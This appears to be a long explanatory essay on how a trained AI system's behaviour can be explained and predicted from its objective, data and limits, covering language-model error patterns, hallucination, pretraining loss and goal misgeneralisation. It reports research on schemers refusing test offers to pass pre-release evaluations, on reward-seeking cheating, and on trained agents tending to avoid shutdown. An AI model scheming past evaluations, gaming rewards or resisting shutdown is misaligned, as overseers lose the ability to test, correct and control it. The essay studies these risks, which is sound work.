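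Real training also stops short of the optimum. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without having tried certain ways of cheating that would have earned more reward. As a result, their behaviour stays closer to that of the original language model. This shortfall is therefore part of the explanation of how they behave. If training had pushed every system to the highest reward, motivations that earn less would have disappeared, and the text a model first learned from would explain less of its behaviour.

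Developers also select among finished systems by testing a model before deciding whether to release it. This step resembles Sober's reading room, since the tests explain why released models pass them but not how any one model came to behave as it does. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that such tests can work against a motivation that training favours. A developer can credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward will accept, giving the developer a reason not to release it. A schemer has a motive to refuse, so schemers may pass tests that remove reward-seekers.

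The model works less well if the order of events in training matters a lot. An agent that tries a form of cheating early on and is penalised a few times may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned reward. Its caution then resembles Boorse's leak, because it lasts by preventing the experiences that would have removed it. Explaining such an agent would require knowing what happened to it and when, not just which behaviour earns the most reward.

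A more serious omission, according to a May 2026 clarification of the model, is what a system may come to want by reflecting on its own motivations. Such reflection might turn out to be the main influence on those motivations. Motivations may also change while a system is in use, particularly if copies of it share memories or communicate with one another. A historical explanation of such a system's behaviour would also have to cover what happened to it after training.

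## Predicting behaviour and errors from the objective

Scientists can explain a policy by the training events that produced it. They can also start from the objective, work out what behaviour would serve it best, and expect the system to do something similar. An engineer who knew only what earned the reward in the corridor could predict that the agent would mostly step right, even though the perfect policy never existed and so had no effect on the agent. The prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that training brought the agent fairly close to the best policy.

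### Goal, environment and limits

The psychologist John Anderson turned such predictions into a method, rational analysis, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). As McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Embers of Autoregression*, three factors define the problem a cognitive system solves: its goal, its environment and its computational limits. A researcher specifies all three, derives the best behaviour under them and compares it with what people do.

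Anderson and Lael Schooler applied the method to forgetting in 1991. They counted words in *New York Times* headlines and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day. The chance fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, much as people's memory for an item does. If searching memory takes effort, a good memory should make the items people are most likely to need the easiest to retrieve. Anderson and Schooler could therefore predict the course of forgetting, an apparent failure of memory, from what memory is for and how often old information becomes useful again.

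Biologists use optimality models in the same way. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Parker studied male dung flies, which spend more than two and a half hours finding each mate and guarding her afterwards. A longer mating fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds fewer, and the male could spend that minute looking for another female. Parker calculated that a male would fertilise the most eggs per hour by mating for about 41 minutes. The flies averaged about 36 minutes. The model predicted their behaviour fairly well, but the calculation can't show whether the five-minute difference arose because the flies fell short of the optimum or because the model was inaccurate.

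Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this style of explanation in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches under a dome. Any dome set on rounded arches creates them, though the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that the building might seem to have been designed around them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many features of organisms were similar by-products. They also complained that when an adaptive story failed, biologists would try another or call the trait the best compromise between competing demands. No observation could then count against the claim that the trait was optimal.

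Unlike biologists, people who study trained networks don't have to guess the objective, because engineers wrote it down. But they can still explain away any failed prediction by adding limits afterwards, since there is nearly always some limit that would have made the agent's unexpected behaviour the best thing to do. To avoid this, researchers can measure the limits separately, or use the analysis to predict something that nobody has yet observed.

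Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend this type of explanation for neural networks in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021). Critics often object that neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain have replaced one incomprehensible object with another. Cao and Yamins reply that people understand a system when they know how its behaviour depends on the factors that produce it. For a network, these factors include the task, the training data and the architecture (how its parts connect). Engineers can change one of them, retrain the network and see what difference it makes.

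Cao and Yamins also propose the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two very different systems that both solve a hard task probably work in similar ways. Knowing that a system performs an easy task reveals little about how it does so. The corridor task is easy in this sense, since an agent can succeed either by looking for the coin or by always stepping right. If the coin were equally often at either end, always stepping right would fail half the time. However, the principle is about systems that solve the task, and there may be many ways to do a hard task badly.

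### The bridge and the detour

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1.00 for crossing a bridge, 0.95 for taking a longer way round and 0 if it falls off the bridge. The best possible policy crosses the bridge. But an agent that falls one time in ten can expect only 0.90 from crossing, so it should take the detour. Crossing is the better choice only if the agent falls less than one time in twenty.

An agent that crosses and sometimes slips behaves almost exactly like a perfect agent and scores 0.90, while an agent that goes round takes none of the perfect agent's steps and scores 0.95. Behaving more like the perfect agent can therefore lower the score, and a score close to the best possible does not show that an agent behaves much like the perfect one.

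Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind for economies in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). A perfectly efficient economy meets a list of conditions. If something prevents one condition from holding, it is generally no longer best to meet all the others, even if a government could. For example, if a monopoly pollutes a river and the government cannot tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may lower prices, raise production and make the river dirtier. More competition would bring the economy closer to the ideal in one respect but might leave people worse off overall.

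In a well-known example from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, an agent walks between two points along the edge of a cliff, losing 1 for each step and 100 for each fall. During training, it makes about one move in ten at random. An algorithm called Q-learning estimates the value of each move as if all later moves will be the best available. It learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off because of the random moves. Another algorithm, Sarsa, estimates values from the moves the agent actually makes, including the random ones. It learns a longer path away from the edge and scores better during training. Predicting either agent's route requires knowing both the rewards and whether the algorithm takes the random moves into account.

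How much we can infer from a good score depends on how much worse the alternatives are. In a single choice, the shortfall is the sum, over the inferior options, of each option's probability multiplied by how much worse it is than the best option. If every inferior option is worse by at least δ, an agent with a shortfall of s picks one of them with a probability of at most s/δ. For an agent that never slips, taking the detour lowers the score by 0.05. A shortfall of 0.001 would mean that it takes the detour at most 2 percent of the time, but a shortfall of 0.05 is compatible with taking it every time. In the corridor, an agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward, so we can calculate exactly how often it misses from a shortfall of 0.08.

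A score is also an average over situations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, bad behaviour in a situation that arises once in 10,000 episodes can lower the score by at most 0.0001. An observer therefore has little reason to expect near-optimal behaviour in rare situations, even from an agent with an excellent score.

The bridge example also shows why it is hard to infer an objective from behaviour. Someone who sees an agent take the detour could conclude that the agent slips too often to risk the bridge, or that crossing the bridge earns less reward than the observer had thought. Putting the agent on the bridge a few hundred times and counting its slips would help decide between these explanations.

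### What a perfect predictor would lose

For language models, even the best possible score is hard to pin down, because text is partly unpredictable. Let p be the true probabilities of the next word in some context and q the probabilities that a model gives. The model's average loss is then

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the text, the loss that would remain if the model's probabilities were exactly right. D(p‖q) is the model's shortfall, its divergence from the text, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

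In a context where one word follows 70 percent of the time and another follows 30 percent of the time, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76, of which 0.61 is entropy and 0.15 is divergence. The second model is overconfident, although it ranks the words in the same order as the first. A model that gave the more common word a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to a word that follows 30 percent of the time.

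Some of a language model's apparent failure would therefore remain even if it predicted perfectly. The perfect predictor in this example would still be wrong 30 percent of the time if it had to name one word. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so people can measure a model's loss but can't say how much of it a perfect predictor would avoid.

### Ciphers and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues used Anderson's three factors to predict where language models would make errors. In their analysis, the goal is next-word prediction, the environment is internet text, and the limits come from the neural network. They left out the later training that makes models follow instructions, because it is much shorter than the training on next-word prediction.

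"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on common tasks of equal difficulty. It also predicted that they would do worse when the right answer was improbable text, even if the task had only one right answer and probability had nothing to do with it. The probability of the input should matter too, but less than the probability of the answer.

The argument for the effect of improbable answers starts from Bayes' rule. Given an input, a predictor should choose the output with the highest P(output | input), which is also the output with the highest P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is. Suppose the task is to decode a message in which someone has moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits the message, so the first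 factor should be zero for every other sentence, and how common the sentences are should make no difference. But a network's estimates rarely reach exactly zero, so how common a sentence is can still affect the answer.

Suppose the message ends in "owl", and the model gives this reading a fit of 0.999 and the rival reading "own" a fit of only 0.001. If "own" is 2,000 times as common in that position, multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.999 for "owl" and 2 for "own", so the model writes "own". These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 made this mistake when it decoded a sentence that ended with "a bridge of their owl". McCoy and colleagues argue that a good but imperfect predictor should behave roughly as if it calculated the two factors separately, but they do not claim that models actually do so.

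"Embers of Autoregression" (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Several of these tasks used three sets of sentences. The first set was 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. The second was the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, which made them less probable. The third was the second set with the words shuffled, which made the sentences highly improbable. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on which set the right answer came from.

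| Task | GPT-4's accuracy, probable answers | GPT-4's accuracy, improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the 13-place cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

In the swapping task, more probable outputs also had more probable inputs, so McCoy and colleagues needed further experiments to attribute the difference to the output. The cipher results do not have this problem because the encoded messages were about equally probable in all three sets.

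The frequency of the task made just as large a difference. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of one place and 76 percent with a shift of three, but only 2 percent with a shift of two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three would have no trouble with two. The most common shifts on the internet are one, three and thirteen, and these were the only ones GPT-4 could decode with any success. GPT-4 also sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy, but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32 percent. It sorted numbers about equally well into ascending and descending order, which people write about almost equally often. However, GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with thirteen, even though thirteen is by far the most common in the collection of web text that McCoy and colleagues examined.

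These mistakes are informative because they help distinguish an imperfect text predictor from an imperfect program written to decode ciphers. A perfect decoding program and a perfect predictor of text in which every decoding is correct would both decode every message correctly, so no decoding test could tell them apart. But an imperfect predictor drifts towards common sentences when it is unsure, and an imperfect decoding program would not do so unless somebody had built in that tendency. With a shift of ten places, which GPT-4 could hardly decode at all, it sometimes answered with well-known sayings, and once with the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The argument from Bayes' rule implies this behaviour for a model that has learned very little about how the output should fit the input.

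Some errors are weaker evidence about the objective than others. Any network trained on internet text would get more practice with common ciphers than rare ones, whatever its objective, so failures on rare ciphers mainly reflect the data. A system trained only to decode people's messages might also turn "owl" into "own". Most people who write such a sentence mean "own", and a decoder that sometimes misreads letters would make fewer mistakes by taking this into account. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would do the same. But training a decoder on messages like those in the test would not encourage it to answer with Shakespeare.

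GPT-4 also made errors that had a different source. When decoding a shift of two, it wrote "decryption" instead of "decision". "Decryption" is the rarer word, so its general frequency cannot explain the error. The instructions' mention of ciphers and decoding seems to have influenced the answer. This is consistent with an analysis of next-word prediction, because words that have just appeared usually make related words more likely, but the effect was not among the three main predictions.

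### A model with two objectives

McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the study with OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (2024). OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a series of written steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. o1 probably also began as a next-word predictor, although OpenAI did not describe its training in detail.

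The model o1 did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the answer was improbable, on every task in which McCoy and colleagues varied the answer's probability.

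Task rarity still affected o1, but the effect was partly hidden because the tasks had become too easy. When all the words in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. Rarity also affected the length of its reasoning. For acronyms, its accuracy was nearly the same with first and second letters, but it wrote far more before answering when it had to use second letters.

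McCoy and colleagues regard these results as support for their approach. Training on reasoning should improve performance on such tasks, and training on prediction should leave a sensitivity to probability, and they found both. The support is weaker than it was in 2023, because they had also allowed that the new training might remove the sensitivity. If it had disappeared, they could have attributed that to the second objective. Gould and Lewontin worried about this freedom to explain either result. An analysis with two objectives makes a firm prediction only if it includes some estimate of how strongly each one shaped the model.

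Newer models may well get all of these tasks right. That would not refute the 2023 analysis, which claimed only that some examples are harder for language models than others. Researchers would then have to look for the pattern in harder examples or in the length of the reasoning.

### Why models guess

Language models often state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the prediction objective produces such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

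Their proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Suppose someone makes a test in which half the items are true statements from real text and half are errors drawn at random from E. They use the language model to sort these items, counting an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items that this method gets wrong, and err is the share of errors in the text that the model produces, then

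err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

Sorting can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to errors in what the model writes. If the model places a falsehood above the threshold, it gives that falsehood a probability of more than 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. Suppose instead that it places truths below the threshold, and that these truths make up 30 percent of real text. A well-calibrated model also gives about 30 percent of its own probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones can take up only a little of that, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

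Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell true dates from false ones better than chance, so err_iiv is near one half. A well-calibrated model that states such birthdays will therefore get almost all of them wrong.

These errors come from models that predict text well but lack some of the facts. A model could avoid them by always answering "I don't know", or by only repeating true sentences from its training text, but it would then predict text poorly. A perfect predictor would also avoid them, but it would need an impossibly large amount of data. As with the bridge, the best course for a limited system differs from the best course for a perfect one. A perfect predictor would put nearly all its probability on the right date, while a predictor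 that lacks the fact does best by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates. This gives a loss of about 5.9 when the text states the date, whereas putting everything on one guess would almost always give an infinite loss. But a model that writes a date by drawing from this even spread will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which estimates the error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. *Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of that work. A calibrated model must produce some falsehoods if a large enough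 share of facts is missing from the training text, and under further assumptions the rate of falsehoods roughly equals that share.

These bounds apply to models that have only learned to predict text. Developers then train them further, partly to reduce such errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing that remains on how people grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small c is. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would do so only when c was above 0.75. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests award points, which they think would do more good than adding special tests for hallucination.

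Recent models differ widely in how often they guess, according to results published in October and November 2026 by Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. These rates do not measure a model's total number of wrong answers, since a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess.

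If these models all began by learning to predict text, as large language models normally do, then prediction alone cannot explain why some of them guess much more often than others. The differences are compatible with the bound, because later training can teach a model to abstain. They are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on industry-wide grading, since we would then expect frequent guessing from every developer's models. The pressure to guess may be real but still possible for a developer to resist. Predicting how often a particular model guesses would require knowing how its developer scored wrong answers and abstentions during later training.

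### How quickly the shortfall is closing

Public evidence about how well the leading models meet the prediction objective was scarce until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text during the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers adopt this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8.

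OpenAI tested all of its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The sample's entropy is fixed, so if the measurements are comparable, any fall in loss narrows the gap between loss and entropy by the same amount. For a model with a loss of 0.76, that gap is 0.15 smaller than GPT-4's. The size of the remaining gap is unknown because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code.

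The gap seems to be closing much faster than it was. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published on the website of the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

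The change in slope has other possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and shouldn't be expected to continue at the same rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubts this but notes that the test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into units, which could affect the comparison if the figures do not correct for it.

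A model's pretraining loss is a poor guide to what it can do after further training. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

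Lower loss has nonetheless come with new abilities. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI wrote in a post that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But in a comment reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is not surprising, because the loss is an average over vast amounts of text. A difficult proof may depend on a few lines, and getting them right hardly changes the average. One can therefore predict that a model with a lower loss will be better at something without knowing which abilities will improve.

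### "Just next-token predictors"

Some people infer from the training objective that language models only predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, for example, calls this an engineering fact. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that this description leaves out too much. They think the description matters in practice because people who regard a system as a mere word predictor may not take its risks seriously or hold it to the standards they would apply to a source of advice.

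Their first argument is that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it into a toy. The makers of WD-40, by contrast, designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the makers ever changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better, so they conclude that it is still just a water displacer. A new use therefore changes what a thing is for only if somebody adapts the thing to that use. Developers adapt language models by training them to answer questions or give advice that people find helpful, so on this view language models are more like Play-Doh.

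This fits both the idea that functions come from selection and the evidence from o1 and o3 that later training changes what models do. But it applies only to models that have had later training. A model trained only to predict text would still be just a next-token predictor, even if many people used it for other tasks.

The second argument is about explanation and also applies to such models. Suppose that one system has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice on baking, both by producing one token at a time. "It predicts the next token" cannot explain why the first system is good at naming pitchers from the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg, because it is equally true of both systems.

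Grzankowski and colleagues compare reducing a language model to prediction with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only things that natural selection acts on. Critics of that view replied that genes succeed or fail as parts of organisms, whose organisation also needs explaining. Similarly, a language model assembles sentences by prediction, but it predicts well only because it has learned a network of associations between words, including words that are far apart. On their account, an explanation that mentions only prediction leaves out this network.

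A defender of the reduction could answer the baseball question by saying that one system learned to predict text about baseball and the other text about baking, which explains the difference without any other function. This is a good answer, but it relies on the data, the second of Anderson's factors, as well as the objective. The defender has in effect given up the word "just", because the same objective with different data produces a different system. Even together, the objective and the data only make it likely that the first system can name pitchers. We can't tell from them whether it stores each name separately or has learned something more general about teams and seasons, which would lead to different mistakes.

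## Working out which goal a policy has

An engineer may know a policy's training objective, training data and score without knowing what its behaviour is directed at. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the corridor, so to find out whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end, the engineer has to put it in new situations or make assumptions about how it errs.

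### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define a set of training-compatible goals. They represent a goal as a reward for each situation the agent could be in, whether or not it visited that situation in training. A goal is training-compatible if, in every visited situation, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under that goal. They let the rewards of unvisited situations vary freely, because changing them does not change any reward the agent received.

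For the corridor agent, the set of goals should include the coin, the right-hand end, the reward itself, and stranger goals such as getting the coin in corridors of seven cells and avoiding it in longer ones. The difficulty of multiple goals, which Scheffler raised for a cat that catches nothing, therefore also arises for an agent that nearly always succeeds.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for an agent that falls short. The corridor agent steps left in about 3 percent of its moves. If its first step is to the left, it can't reach the coin in the two moves that remain, so that step is not the best action if its goal is the coin or the right-hand end. The definition therefore excludes both goals and admits only those for which a first step in either direction is equally good. One remedy is to consider only the action the agent takes most often in each situation, and another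 is to admit every goal on which the agent's shortfall would have been small. Both bring the coin and the right-hand end back into the set, but the second admits more goals the larger the shortfall it allows.

Krakovna and Kramar use the set of compatible goals to predict how a trained agent would behave if it could shut itself down in a new situation. Suppose the agent could instead go to any of n other situations and keep returning there. If a compatible goal favours shutting down, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those n situations gives another compatible goal. This new goal favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. If n is 9, at least 90 percent of the goals favour carrying on.

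The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards and that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. The second assumption is doubtful, because networks seem to learn some goals much more easily than others.

### Moving the coin

Suppose an observer is trying to work out whether the corridor agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand end. By Bayes' rule, each episode multiplies the odds between these two hypotheses by the ratio of the outcome's probability under one to its probability under the other. In the training levels, a success is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, and so is a failure. The ratio is therefore 1 for all 92 successes and 8 failures, and the odds after 100 episodes are the same as at the start.

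Now engineers put the coin at the left-hand end, and the agent goes right. Suppose a policy heads for its goal 92 percent of the time and for the other end 8 percent of the time. This run has a probability of 0.92 if the agent's goal is the right-hand end and 0.08 if it is the coin, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the right-hand end by 11.5. An observer who began with odds of 100 to 1 for the coin would still favour the coin by nearly 9 to 1, but would favour the right-hand end after a second such run.

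The factor depends heavily on how the observer thinks the agent errs. If the agent's errors are independent slips at each step, an agent pursuing the coin would need three slips in a row to end up at the wrong end. This would happen about twice in 100,000 episodes, so one such run would favour the right-hand end as the goal by about 45,000 to 1. But the agent may be pursuing coins with a network that can't detect one on its left, because it has never encountered one there. It might then go right by default, and the observer would learn very little from the run.

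Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test on trained networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

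Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59 percent of them, compared with 55.5 percent for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards, not from seeking coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

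"The right-hand end" also covers more than one goal, since the agent could have been running towards the wall or simply running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "move right" better than "reach the wall". The network also had a critic, which estimated future reward and helped to train the part that chose the actions. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin on the screen had no discernible effect on them. "Reach the wall" therefore fits the critic better, while "move right" fits the part that chose the actions, so an explanation that gives the whole system one goal would be wrong about one of these parts.

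In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Both colour and shape had predicted the reward perfectly in training, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89 percent of the time. Langosco and colleagues report that agents in their experiments behaved consistently when they repeated training from different random starting points. This would be surprising if the learned goal were a random choice among those compatible with the training reward. They suggest that networks tend to learn goals that depend on simpler features or that offer more frequent reward.

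More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level and then pursued coins anywhere in the level.

### Wrong goals with good scores

An agent with the wrong goal can score well even when some training levels would expose the error. Suppose the coin is at the left-hand end of the corridor in 8 percent of training levels. An agent that always walks to the right-hand end gets the coin in 92 percent of episodes, so its shortfall is 0.08. An agent that pursues the coin in every level but fails to reach it in 8 percent of episodes has the same shortfall.

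*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal loses reward, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then falls short of the best possible average return by at most α. If training guarantees only that the shortfall is at most ε, and α is no greater than ε, it may produce such a policy. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

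They then measured this in simple mazes. In one, a mouse searched for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. After ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. In another maze, the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating the two in about 1 percent of training levels was enough. The threshold varies between tasks, and an engineer can't determine it from the score.

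Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to reduce its largest shortfall instead of its average one. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short and gives it more of them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are the levels where the cheese is far from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result on this objective has a shortfall of at most ε on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. In the corner maze, 1 percent of telling levels was enough for every version they tried. But the adversary needs an estimate of how well the agent could have done. In a third game, one version's estimate was so poor that it did worse than ordinary training.

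These results treat having the wrong goal and lacking ability as separate failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and estimate whether they can reach them. The distinction is less clear for these agents. One that wrongly estimates it can reach a target has misjudged its abilities, but the mistake can also make it pursue the wrong target.

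### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from behaviour, for example so that a machine can learn what a person wants by watching. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything, for instance, makes all behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb picks one candidate but does not show that the others are wrong.

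Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards share their optimal policies. A reward R₂ has the same best actions as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ, which assigns a number to each situation s, such that for every action

E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when the action is best under R₁. Here s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount for delay and E stands for the average. Ψ(s) is the most reward that an agent can expect from s under R₂. One can choose any values for Ψ, and any positive penalties for the inferior actions, and construct a matching reward. Someone who watched an agent that never slips cross the bridge would therefore learn that it prefers the bridge to the detour, but not by how much.

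Mistakes can provide some of the missing information if the observer knows what pattern they follow. A common assumption is that an agent makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, choosing the better of two with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value and β measures how reliable the agent is. If β is 10, the agent chooses correctly 62 percent of the time when the difference is 0.05 and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 0.5. Its error rate therefore shows how much more it values one option than the other, and Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour with this pattern of mistakes leaves fewer possible rewards than perfect behaviour does.

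Small changes in the environment can expose differences between rewards that were equivalent before. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B average 0.5, and so do rewards of 10 and −9, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish them. If the action later always leads to A, it is worth 1 under the first reward and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of actions change like this, the old behaviour may put essentially no limit on what the reward implies in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

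Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a case of this in a trained network. An agent had to reach a green block, which it covered on arrival. They trained a second network to predict the reward. This network predicted a reward whenever no block was visible, though they had expected it to detect when the agent was on the block. Agents trained on this mistaken reward did almost as well as agents trained on the real one, even in a new environment with two blocks. But if the environment contained an object that made all the blocks vanish, the mistaken reward would lead the agent to that object.

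Observing the agent in more environments can help narrow down the possible rewards, which is the reason for moving the coin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how sufficiently different environments, or two different rates of discounting the future, can resolve the ambiguity for agents whose choices include a certain kind of randomness. Inferring the reward this way assumes that the observer already knows how the agent's choices depend on it.

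It is also hard to tell whether someone wants a thing for itself or as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

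Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can confuse what people value for its own sake with what they value for what it leads to. In their example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state to reach a very rewarding one. People value the unpleasant state because it leads to the rewarding one, but the method learns to reward the unpleasant state itself, and an agent trained on that reward stays there forever. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a game where the only reward came from opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

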